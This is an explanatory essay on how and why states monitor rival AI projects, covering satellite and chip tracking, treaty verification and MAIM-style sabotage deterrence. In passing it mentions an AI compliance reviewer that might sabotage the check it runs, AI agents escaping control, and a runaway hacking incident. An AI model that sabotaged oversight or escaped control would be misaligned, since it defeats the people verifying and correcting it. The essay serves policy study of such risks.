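# Why states monitor rivals' AI projects: verification, deterrence and intervention

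## What monitoring a rival's AI project means, and what it can be for

Monitoring a rival's AI project means gathering and assessing information about another state's effort to build advanced artificial intelligence, with or without that state's consent. A government may use the results to check whether its rival is keeping an agreement, to back up a threat, to learn where and when to sabotage the work, or to decide what to prepare for at home.

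Some of this monitoring already happens. In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*, 2026). A draft congressional spending bill for the 2027 financial year would require the State Department to report within 180 days on Chinese AI, including progress towards systems that do research and improve themselves without human intervention (Dang, *US lawmakers move to mandate first comprehensive review of China's AI capabilities*).

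### The parts of a frontier AI project

A frontier AI project is an effort to build AI systems that match or surpass the most capable in existence. Developers train such a system by adjusting a vast set of internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. Anyone who copies the finished weights has in effect copied the system. Training takes many thousands of specialised chips running together in data centres, and the computing power they provide is known as "compute".

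In November 2026, the largest site in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, by the research group Epoch AI, could draw about 1,037 megawatts for its computing equipment, more than the roughly 800 megawatts the city of San Diego uses on average. Epoch AI estimates that the record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The biggest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to its *AI data centers*. The cost model in Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) of such capacity at roughly $38 billion, including $26 billion for servers and networking.

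The chips come through a narrow supply chain. As Koopmanschap and Barten noted in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside them, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the lithography machines that the most advanced factories need. A state that wants to know where chips go can therefore start with a few companies.

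People matter as well, including many who are not researchers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) lists data centre operators, cooling technicians and hardware vendors among those who might know of an undeclared site. The remaining ingredients are training data and algorithms. Algorithms are the methods developers use to turn compute and data into a capable system, and a company can hide them much more easily than physical infrastructure such as a substation.

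### Why a rival might fear it

Two fears about a rival's AI project recur: that it will succeed, and that it will go wrong. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI as a national security problem, describes both.

If the project succeeds, its owner may gain a decisive military lead. Hendrycks and his co-authors imagine AI that locates nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers, or makes missile defence work, so that a rival can no longer rely on its nuclear arsenal for protection. They call this a "strategic monopoly" and distinguish it from a lesser advantage, such as a crippling cyberweapon, that would leave nuclear deterrence intact. Their chief concern is superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks, because its owner could use it to speed up every kind of weapons research.

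The project's developers may lose control of the system, and the damage could spread to other countries. The paper's concern here is fully automated AI research, in which AI systems design their successors with little human involvement. The authors imagine 10,000 copies of one AI researcher, each working at 100 times human pace. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would fit into a year, and safeguards might not keep up. These figures are illustrative rather than measured, but a government may start monitoring the project simply because it cannot rule the forecast out.

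The two fears also call for somewhat different information. A state that fears domination wants to know how capable the rival's systems are and what its leaders intend to do with them. Good intentions do little to reassure a state that fears an accident, so it has reason to ask about the safeguards in a friendly country's laboratory as well as in a rival's.

### How a state finds out

**Satellite and thermal imagery.** Analysts recognise an AI data centre by its combination of cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. They estimate how much power the computers use from the number and size of the cooling fans, and Epoch AI reckons that four in five of its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. Thermal images help show whether the equipment is running. Images can also show that a company's own account is wrong. In April 2025 the developer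 of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures were complete, but the Federation of American Scientists found in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* that an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations. Neither satellite nor thermal images directly show the chips indoors or what they compute.

In *What is Intelligence?*, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence defines signals intelligence as intelligence from intercepted signals of every kind, including communications. For AI, the obvious targets are developers, data centres and chip makers. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that a single undisclosed flaw in the iPhone or the workplace messaging program Slack would be enough to spy on projects at most AI companies.

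**Human sources** include recruited agents, whistleblowers and people who talk carelessly. They can report on things that leave no physical trace, such as a new training method or an order from a minister, but they may be mistaken or lying.

**Financial, trade and energy records.** In *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), Wasil, Reed and colleagues propose checking customs data for regions that import far more chips than their known data centres need. Large payments to chip sellers and unexplained loads on the electricity grid are also clues. Such records tend to show who owns chips better than where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them, but only 15% to a particular facility. Epoch AI's mapping of sites has since improved, and in December 2026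 it estimated that it covered 46% of the world's AI compute, with a margin of error from 30% to 79%.

**Open publications.** Building permits, company statements, research papers and local news are free to read, and they often give details that satellite pictures can't show. Government documents can be just as useful. The research organisation C4ADS (2026), which works from public records, found references to American and Taiwanese technology in papers on data centre projects in China's Xinjiang region.

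In an **inspection by consent**, inspectors enter a data centre, a chip factory or a developer's offices to count equipment, check records and interview staff. Inspections can settle questions that outside observation leaves open, but the host has to let the inspectors in. The other methods mostly don't need permission. Arms control experts use the term "national technical means" for a state's own methods of watching others from outside, such as satellites and signals interception.

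### Three aims, and the line between watching and acting

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps an agreed rule. Wasil and colleagues want this evidence to arrive before a violator gains a meaningful advantage, and to be reliable enough that it would very probably reveal a violation. Deterrence discourages an act by making its expected result worse for the actor. Intervention is action to slow, disable or destroy another state's project without its consent, by anything from a corrupted file to a missile.

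Hendrycks and colleagues sort a state's tools by whether they gather information or disable a project, and by whether the state acts alone or with others. Gathering information is espionage when a state does it alone and verification when states do it together. Disabling a project is sabotage when a state does it alone. For doing so together, they suggest joint off-switches, which would let the parties halt AI work by agreement.

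A state can therefore monitor a rival's AI project without interfering with it. Two states could inspect each other's data centres for decades without either disabling anything, and an intelligence agency can follow a project for years and only write reports. A government can also order sabotage on very poor information.

Deterrence is not a separate category in the scheme, because it combines the two kinds of tool. It depends on a rival believing that someone is watching and could sabotage its project, and if it works, the sabotage never happens. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a regime based on this idea, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals expect any bid for AI dominance to be met with sabotage.

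In practice, monitoring can be hard to separate from intervention. Access that lets an agency read a laboratory's files may also let it alter them, and the paper's escalation ladder goes directly from espionage to stealing model weights and spoiling training runs. A laboratory that discovers an intruder cannot easily tell whether the intruder came to spy, steal or sabotage.

The aims differ most in the standard of evidence they require. Two kinds of error matter throughout: false alarms, in which a state judges a harmless project dangerous, and missed projects, in which it fails to notice a dangerous one.

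| | Verification | Deterrence | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Question** | Does the rival keep the agreed rule? | Is the rival nearing an act that would bring a response? | What would stop this project, and how long is left? |
| **Whom the evidence must convince** | The parties to the agreement | The watching state's leaders, and the rival's | The intervening state's own leaders |
| **How soon** | Before cheating brings a real advantage | While the rival can still turn back | Before the project finishes or moves out of reach |
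| **Shown or hidden** | Mostly shown, at least to the parties | Shown in part; sources stay secret | Hidden at least until the action |
| **Cost of a false alarm** | A needless dispute, and less trust in the agreement | A threat against a harmless project | An attack on a harmless site, and perhaps retaliation |
| **Cost of a missed project** | The honest party falls behind | The threat comes too late or never | The chance to act passes |

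### One unexplained data centre

Imagine that analysts in one country, Arden, notice a new complex in a rival country, Boria. The complex has four long halls, a substation and enough cooling for about 300 megawatts of computing equipment. The permits name a company that nobody in Arden has heard of.

Analysts work from fragmentary evidence. At a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, in northern China, cars were parked outside one hall, and coloured smears in an image suggested that its cooling fans were turning. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* concludes from this that the hall had begun operating by May 2026. It puts the whole site at 170 megawatts by August, with computing power equal to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common yardstick. A site's purpose is harder to establish than its size. For another large site in the same region, Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates the power at 221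 megawatts but describes the chips only as "possibly owned and used by ByteDance", the company behind TikTok.

Arden's analysts can make similar estimates. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a figure of about 130 megawatts for 100,000 H100 chips, so the complex could hold some 230,000 of them. At Epoch AI's average price, it would cost about $11 billion, a serious investment, but it would be less than a third the size of the largest known site. It would suit a frontier training run, automated AI research or an ordinary cloud service. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) illustrates a false alarm with almost the same case, in which American officials see China stockpiling chips for a nationwide cloud programme and conclude that it is surging ahead.

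Suppose first that Arden and Boria have an agreement under which each must register its large AI data centres and keep its training runs below a fixed limit. Arden's analysts start by checking whether the complex is in the register. If it isn't, Boria has broken the rule, whatever the chips are being used for. If it is, the analysts still need to find out what runs inside, and Arden can ask for an inspection. Arden has to persuade other governments, some of which distrust it, so a satellite photograph it can share is more useful than an intercepted call it has to keep secret. Boria also has a chance to respond. The inspectors may find that the complex runs a cloud service and that the discrepancy was a clerical error, in which case correcting the register ends the dispute.

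Without the agreement, Arden has no register to check. If it has warned that it will sabotage any bid for AI dominance, its analysts have to judge whether the complex is part of such a bid, and the warning works only if Boria's leaders believe that Arden can tell. To convince them, an Arden envoy might privately mention the site's power supply and the name of its chief engineer. Each such detail makes the warning more believable but also helps Boria find the leak. Boria might then slow the work, invite Arden's experts in, or move its most sensitive research somewhere less visible. If the complex was only ever a cloud service, Boria learns that harmless projects draw threats too.

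Finally, suppose that Arden's leaders are thinking of disabling the complex. They still need to know what it is for, but they also need to know which hall matters, which cable or program they could disable to stop the work, whether a second site holds a copy of the weights, and who is in the building at night. Few people may see the file, because a leak would give Boria time to repair the weakness or move the project. This secrecy also means that no outsider tests the analysts' reading and Boria has no chance to explain. Arden's leaders could wait for better evidence, but the project might finish first. Or they could act on what they have and discover afterwards that they have cut off a cloud service that Boria's hospitals and banks relied on.

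## Monitoring to verify an agreement

With an agreement in place, Arden could have asked to see inside the Borian complex before anyone considered cutting a cable. Supporters of verification go further and argue that rival states won't hold back on AI at all unless each can see that the other is holding back too.

### Why restraint depends on checking

When asked whether the United States would pause frontier AI development if the risks became intolerable, Vice President JD Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* treats his answer as a case of the "assurance dilemma", in which two rivals may both want a deal but have no way of knowing whether the other will keep it. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) noticed the same worry among lawmakers in both countries,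 who appeared to be backing away from stricter AI rules for fear of falling behind.

Restraint by one country may also achieve very little, because that country would still be exposed to accidents caused by a less careful rival and to terrorists using the rival's AI systems.

Monitoring can make it worthwhile for a state to hold back even when it is less sure that its rival will. Suppose, for illustration, that a state scores mutual restraint at 10, an open race at 4, racing while its rival holds back at 8, and holding back while its rival races at 0. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back scores 10p on average and racing scores 8p + 4(1 − p), so holding back is better only when p is above two thirds. Now suppose inspectors would expose cheating early enough for the honest state to catch up, which raises the score for holding back while the rival races from 0 to 3. Holding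 back is then better whenever p is above one third.

Verification works for a government that prefers mutual restraint. One that would rather win, and scores a solo lead at 12, will race however much it trusts its rival. Verification can change that government's decision only if early discovery would remove most of the gain from cheating. It isn't clear which kind of government the United States has. In September 2026 President Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

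Verification could also have commercial benefits. When Baker and colleagues wrote, the United States was restricting exports of its best AI chips to more than a dozen countries, which blocked harmless uses along with military ones. An exporting country that could check how buyers used the chips would have less need for a blanket ban.

### What the evidence has to do

An agreement needs a rule that somebody can check. Amodo, which builds verification tools, gives two examples in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*: that a data centre is serving one specific model that has passed certain tests, or that a training run is following agreed code and data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses a limit on the compute that goes into pre-training, the long first stage of training, as a stand-in for a better rule. An ideal rule might require international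 approval of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, but its authors think the science of AI safety is too undeveloped for that. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that even flawless proof that a run stayed below the limit would not show that the limit was the right one.

The parties also have to declare what they own and what they do with it, so that inspectors have specific claims to check. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), an advisory brief, warns that reports by developers on their own systems do not replace outside oversight. Denials are especially hard to check, and *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, lists this "asymmetric burden of proof" among the main challenges. A state can prove that it has a data centre by letting inspectors in, but however many it shows them, it hasn't proved that there are no others.

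Monitoring must produce findings in time, and other governments must be able to examine them, or a violation becomes one state's word against another's. If an agreement banned training runs above 10^26 arithmetic operations, the 230,000 H100 chips that might fit in the Borian complex would cross the limit in about 13 days. This assumes that each chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. An inspector who came every three months could easily miss the whole run, so either visits must be very frequent or something must keep a reliable record between them.

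### From satellite pictures to sealed records

In August 2024, Wasil and colleagues sorted ten verification methods into three classes: national technical means, methods that need the suspected country's approval, and methods that depend on rules about hardware, such as requiring chips to report their location. Much of the later work develops the hardware methods, because neither satellites nor visiting inspectors can easily tell what chips have computed.

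*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes one way to monitor compliance with an agreement. Devices called network taps copy the data that passes between chips. The system then computes a hash of each record, a short digital fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the record, and the host hands over the hashes. Inspectors pick records at random, and a computer with no outside connection compares them with what the host declared, without the full data leaving the building.

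Random sampling reduces the number of records inspectors need to check. If one record in a hundred is false, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one false record. A host that falsifies fewer records is more likely to escape detection, but it also hides less work.

A host might also leave a job out of the records. Inspectors can look for this by comparing the total declared work with what the chips could have done. If power meters suggest that the chips were heavily used all month but the declared jobs account for only three weeks, the host would have to explain the remaining week.

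Baker and colleagues combine such tools into six layers, three using machines and three relying on people. Their design covers work that uses thousands of chips over several months, but not smaller work.

| Layer | What it does | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Keep traces of what each chip runs | A supplier may have planted a flaw; insecure chips may need replacing |
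| Network taps | Copy traffic between chips and compare it with declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Measure power use and similar signals to see whether declared work adds up | Analysis probably needs separate computers that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | Give staff a protected way to report violations | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
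| Interviews | Look for inconsistencies in what staff say | Accomplices may lie well |
| National intelligence | Gathers evidence through agents, hacking and interception | Outsiders struggle to check it |

The layers are useful together because they fail for different reasons. A chip maker could hide a back door in its own product, but a tap that both sides have vetted would still copy the traffic. Disguised traffic might get past the tap, but it would still use electricity, and an engineer who knows about a second set of books can report it even if the monitoring devices detect nothing. If six fully independent layers each had only an even chance of catching a violation, all six would miss it one time in 64. In practice, the layers aren't fully independent. A government willing to jail whistleblowers will probably also coach its staff for interviews, and Baker and colleagues claim only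 that the layers are "largely" independent.

The personnel layers could start with relatively little preparation, but in July 2025 Baker and colleagues expected that states could get around the machine layers until much more research was done. An agreement signed in a hurry would therefore rely on the personnel layers at first.

### Inspecting without stealing

Developers have good reason to keep inspectors out. The code, data and weights that would prove compliance are also what a rival would most like to steal, and inspectors can't forget a training method once they have read it. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, describes "privacy-preserving" computation as a way around this problem. One side runs agreed code on its private data, and the other side gets the result and assurance that the right code ran on the right data, without seeing the data itself.

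Each side has reason to distrust a computer used for verification if the other side owns it. The Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* outlines a scheme that combines narrow-purpose verification devices inside ordinary data centres with a separate, neutral data centre, verified by both parties, that runs the confidential computations. A device with one job should be easier to examine for hidden functions than a general-purpose AI chip.

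AI systems could do some of the reviewing needed to verify an agreement. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) proposes AI reviewers that read a developer's code, experiment logs and research documents and report only what matters for compliance. Such a reviewer might report that a program contains a new training algorithm without disclosing how the algorithm works. Similar software could screen users' requests to AI models and the models' outputs for forbidden research.

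AI review would spare developers from having foreign engineers read their code, but inspectors would have to trust the reviewing model. They would need to know that it saw all the code every time, and the developer might find ways to trick it. The model might even sabotage the check, a possibility that Scher takes seriously and a problem for a treaty meant to guard against AI systems nobody can fully trust. AI review looks most useful as a first filter, with people examining whatever it flags.

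### Finding what nobody declared

All of this machinery sits in declared buildings. To find undeclared ones, a state can search for suspicious buildings or track the chips. A search has to cover the rival's whole territory, and the computers may be underground or inside an old factory. Only a handful of manufacturers make the chips, so the parties can count them as they leave the factory, then subtract those located or destroyed to find how many are missing. The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 takes this approach and aims to locate every cluster of any size. A shortfall in the count also gives the search for buildings a starting point, because the parties can question the last recorded owner of the missing chips.

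The subtraction has to be very accurate, though. The world has roughly 20.2 million frontier AI chips, so a count that missed only 1% would miss about 200,000, nearly enough to fill the Borian complex. Chips sold before the treaty would be the hardest to account for, because nobody had to keep track of them.

Scher considers secret data centres the hardest part of the problem. The paper lists 28 mechanisms for checking compliance with limits on AI research, eight of them aimed at covert projects, and ranks them by roughly weighing cost against benefit.

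The first way to monitor compliance is through whistleblowers. Scher bases the proposal on the whistleblower programme of the SEC, the American financial regulator, which gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. People inside a secret state project may care less about money than about their own safety, so the paper suggests offering asylum to their whole family.

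The next two methods are forms of intelligence gathering. Agencies can watch organisations and people already known to have the necessary skills, looking for chip rentals, unusual hiring or revealing conversations. They can also look for projects that nobody suspects. Scher thinks finding these is harder than finding secret weapons programmes was, because data centres and chips are the only ingredients with much of a physical presence, and research needs relatively few chips.

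The next method is to interview researchers and officials, perhaps with someone from the interviewee's own government in the room to prevent abuse. Search warrants are another option, since research tends to leave notes and files behind. An international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve the searches. This is meant to keep the host from going easy on itself and a foreign power from searching wherever it likes.

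The remaining three are weaker or riskier. Leaders could declare publicly that joining a secret project is a serious offence even under orders, which might discourage some people but is not really verification. Lie detectors might give inspectors a reason to investigate further, although scientists have not established that they work as screening tools. In a sting operation, agents would pose as recruiters for an illegal project or as customers for illegal chips and see who accepted. Scher warns that governments could use such tools for political repression, and a state permitted to interrogate its scientists might abuse that power.

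### Why limits on research are harder to check

Even if monitoring mostly works for large training runs, it may fail for research. Better algorithms let a developer do more with the same chips, so a treaty that limits only compute will weaken as methods improve. But a new method may begin as a few lines of code, and many experiments that test such ideas are too small for any known system to detect reliably.

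Scher, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and supports a halt to the development of superintelligence, concedes the point about small experiments but argues that many ideas that work on a small scale fail on a large one, so researchers at the frontier eventually need more chips and become easier to detect. Scher also argues that few people have the skills, perhaps tens of thousands worldwide, and that most of them would stop if the work became a crime. Scher's informal guess is that effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but a state's criminal law would do little to deter its own secret programme.

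The best answer to the problem of secret research is to monitor large data centres. Suppose Boria discovers a better training method in a hidden laboratory with a few hundred chips. It would need many more chips to build a frontier system with that method, and most of those are at monitored sites. Inspectors who review the training code there can ask where an unfamiliar method came from. They could then stop Boria from using the method at scale on monitored chips, even though they had not prevented the research.

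Automation weakens several of these answers. Scher expects that by the time a treaty takes effect, AI systems will do a substantial share of AI research and possibly all of it. A project that no longer needs scarce experts has fewer people who could inform on it, and interviews and offers of asylum don't work on copies of a model. Intrusive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than intrusive monitoring of people, but it works only where inspectors know that the systems are running. If the machine layers mature, a state could reasonably rely on these methods when signing a limit on large training runs. Signing a research ban would be much riskier, and the state should expect the ban to slow a determined cheat but not to expose every violation.

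### Secret intelligence and the arms-control record

Intelligence agencies will watch a rival whether or not a treaty requires it, but their findings are hard to use in a system that depends on shared evidence. If Arden intercepts a call in which a Borian engineer mentions a hall that isn't in the register, it can keep the recording secret and still use it to decide where to request an inspection. The inspectors then produce evidence that everyone can examine.

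If Boria refuses the visit, that counts against it. Baker and colleagues point to nuclear non-proliferation, where refusing to cooperate can create a presumption of guilt. But Boria may have an innocent reason to refuse, such as a fear that the inspectors' floor plans will end up with Arden's air force.

Arms control treaties have allowed this kind of monitoring for half a century. In the SALT I agreements of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted each other's national technical means and promised not to interfere with them or use deliberate concealment to impede them. Scher notes that treaties kept the protection against interference up to and including New START, the 2010 agreement on long-range nuclear weapons. An AI treaty could include both promises, so that no party would dazzle a satellite or build a false roof over its cooling equipment. The protection would be less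 useful than it was in 1972, because photographs of missile silos provide most of the evidence needed to verify a treaty on missile numbers, while photographs of data centres would provide much less of the evidence needed to verify an AI treaty.

The Open Skies Treaty, signed in 1992, addressed the problem of sharing evidence by letting its members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory and letting any member obtain the pictures. The cameras were limited to a resolution of about 30 centimetres, which commercial satellites now roughly match. The treaty was useful mainly because its members agreed in advance how to collect the evidence and who could have it, which made the pictures hard to dismiss as a rival's forgery. But it still depended on goodwill, and the United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021.

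The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further than either. Any member can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any facility in another member state, and the host has no right to refuse. The host can still protect unrelated secrets, for instance by covering equipment, and the organisation's executive council can block a request that it considers frivolous. No member has ever requested a challenge inspection. Perhaps the threat of one discourages cheating, but states have other reasons not to request one. A challenge is a public accusation, it may hint at secret sources, and an inspection that finds nothing embarrasses the accuser. Members of an AI treaty that relied on challenges might be just as reluctant to use them. Routine visits and random selection avoid this problem because no state has to accuse another.

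China already admits foreign inspectors. *Local detours on a narrow path* points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites there alongside two Chinese agencies. This is a modest precedent, since China is a recognised nuclear-weapon state and chooses which civil facilities to offer. An AI treaty would need access to sites that China would rather not offer.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) concludes from this history that, with the right preparation, the foreseeable problems of checking AI hardware should be no worse than those that nuclear treaties managed. States would need secure, affordable ways to inspect hardware without exposing secrets, and an incomplete system set up early, with legal powers that they could extend quickly once there was political will. Baker and colleagues cite the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as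 shocks that produced deep and fairly quick cooperation. An AI disaster could create political will just as suddenly, but a government that began designing sensors only after the disaster would be years too late.

### Where Washington and Beijing stand

The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI, though not yet about inspections. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes the talks as a key result of the May 2026 summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in Beijing. Officials discussed AI and trade in New York on 20 September (Reuters, *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI*, 2026). Five days later, after Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI (Berkowitz,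 *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), so the title doesn't mean that the talks cover only systems far beyond human ability.

Some have compared the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but its purpose remains vague. Stan (2026) observed in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that public statements do not identify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American side in New York, has mentioned AI agents that escape control and attacks by non-state groups. Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* reports that he blamed OpenAI's management for one event that might qualify as an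 incident, a runaway hacking attack on the AI platform Hugging Face.

*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, set out questions for the next round of US-China talks: which events the parties must report, how quickly, what information they must share, and what happens if one of them fails to report. To answer the last question, each side would need a way to learn about incidents the other had not reported.

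That next round was due by November, but it is unclear from public accounts whether officials held a session separate from the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. The Straits Times reported that Bessent said beforehand that the leaders' meeting would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release. Trump and Xi met on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) records Xi's call for more coordination on AI risks but mentions no session of the dialogue. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next exchange as scheduled for that month.

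The Shenzhen meeting did produce one apparent rule, that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to this, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the rule would work. Checking compliance would be extremely difficult, because an inspector would have to reconstruct who decided what inside a rival's command system. The Oxford report puts detailed rules on mobile AI-enabled weapons among those with the poorest political prospects for verification.

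So far the United States and China have not agreed to limit frontier AI projects, register sites or allow inspections. American officials may want to keep it that way. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, wrote in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad.

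In the Caixin article, Gilad Abiri argues that incident reports help only after something has gone wrong, and that the two countries should discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. A modest next step would be a rule that every such system must first pass certain tests. Verification tools could then be used to check a narrow requirement, which would be much easier to verify than a research ban.

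On 24 November 2026, a group of Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper on the possibilities and limits of cooperation. It discusses how to turn broad aims into concrete claims that someone can check, and names three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. These appear to match the tools above, with inspectors and audits under oversight, cryptographic evidence under proof, and monitored chips and data centres under infrastructure. The researchers accept that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more testing. They also want research on them that both countries can trust. Such trust matters because neither country is likely to install a sensor that the other designed alone.

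## Monitoring to deter a rival

No agreement obliges the United States or China to open its data centres to the other, so each has to respond to the other's AI projects based on what its own agencies can find out. One response is to threaten sabotage, which is the basis of the Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) regime that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed in March 2025. Critics soon objected, and Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied to them that September in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*.

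### The case for threatening sabotage

The argument starts from two fears about a rival's project, that it will succeed and that it will go wrong. Promises would do little to calm the first. Hendrycks and Khoja write that Russia would not be reassured if the United States said its superintelligence was for peaceful use. They think the most likely route to dominance is fully automated AI research, which they say most frontier companies are planning. Even allies have reason to fear that the project will go wrong.

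Hendrycks and Khoja conclude that a powerful state won't stay passive while its rival approaches superintelligence. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which presents the strategy to general readers, describes a scenario in which China is the first to get close to self-improving superintelligence. The United States might then reasonably threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centres, and Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin might do much the same if the Americans were ahead.

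Sabotage also looks feasible. The largest data centres are too big and too hot to hide easily underground, security at most laboratories is lax, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile. A developer could fix some of these weaknesses, but doing so would take time and money that its competitors were spending on better AI. Intelligence agencies would need little persuading, because their job already includes spying on rivals' technology and preparing to disrupt it.

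If this is right, a leader tempted to bid for dominance should expect the bid to fail, and may decide not to make it. To make this deterrence orderly, Hendrycks and his co-authors describe an escalation ladder that rises from espionage through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres to wider hostilities that threaten assets unrelated to AI. Starting with the lower steps gives the rival a chance to stop. They also want governments to discuss their red lines, avoid fortifying AI projects in ways that look like preparation for such a bid, and add inspections over time. Hendrycks and Khoja hope such a regime would hold for some years, until states can replace it with one they can verify.

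The name MAIM echoes Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. MAD relies on retaliation, whereas under MAIM a state disables a rival's AI project before it is finished. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves compare MAIM to American action to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

This difference answers part of a critique by Wildeford and Delaney. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, they list seven features that made nuclear deterrence effective and doubt that AI has any of them to the same degree. Two of these are knowing who attacked and having forces that survive to strike back. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state planning to act first needs neither, and they are right, because a laboratory director who expects somebody to wreck the project has reason to hesitate without knowing who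 it will be. But a state that acts first needs four other features on the list at least as much as one that retaliates: a red line that everyone can recognise, a clear view of the rival crossing it, an attack that almost certainly works and a shared understanding of the rules.

### What the watcher must see and show

Suppose Arden has told Boria that it will disable any project that attempts fully automated AI research. Arden must show Boria that it is watching, and it must also recognise such an attempt when it happens. That may be hard, because a spy could know who the chief engineer is without knowing whether people or AI systems are choosing the next experiment.

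Arden has to keep watching after Boria backs down. Every deterrent threat includes a promise not to attack if the rival complies. Boria has little reason to stop if it expects an attack anyway, and Arden can keep its promise only if it can tell that the work has stopped. If Arden loses its source in the laboratory, Boria may restart unseen, or Arden may assume that work has resumed and attack an idle project.

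### Seven conditions and one red line

In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute condenses the theory of deterrence into a checklist. A threat should work if:

1. the rival can't do the unwanted thing without crossing the red line;
2. the threatening state can monitor the line;
3. it can communicate the line clearly;
4. the rival believes that it is able to carry out the threat;
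5. the rival believes that it is willing to;
6. the threatened cost outweighs what the rival stands to gain;
7. the rival's leaders respond to costs and benefits.

Fully automated AI research is the obvious red line to test, because Hendrycks offers it as an example. He expects the process to take months, long enough for rivals to notice and disrupt it.

A state could quite possibly gain dominance without crossing this line, because the line applies only to "fully" automated AI research. If AI systems did nine tenths of the research almost instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, the research would still go ten times faster, which is the speed-up that worried Hendrycks and his co-authors. A laboratory could therefore get most of the benefit while keeping a few people in charge of approvals. Abecassis and other critics call this "salami slicing", in which a rival advances in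 steps so small that none of them justifies a response. This may have begun. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), AI coding agents now play such a large part in AI engineering that an intelligence explosion is arguably in its early stages. A line drawn at a certain speed-up would match the danger better, but a foreign government would find the speed-up even harder to measure.

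AI abilities tend to advance together, so a model built to write better software will also be better at AI research. Developers can't reliably predict how good their next model will be, and they often make a finished model more capable by giving it new tools or further training. Abecassis points out that a foreign agency trying to monitor them faces all of this uncertainty at a distance.

The time available is also in dispute. Abecassis thinks that automated research might move too fast for anyone to identify it and respond, while Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months to years between automated research and superintelligence. Suppose Arden needs six weeks to confirm that a rival has automated its research, and its leaders need four more to agree on a response. They would have 42 weeks left if the process took a year, but a two-month process would be over before they decided.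 Both cases are close to the range that Hendrycks and Khoja accept, so there is "plenty of time" only towards the slower end of that range.

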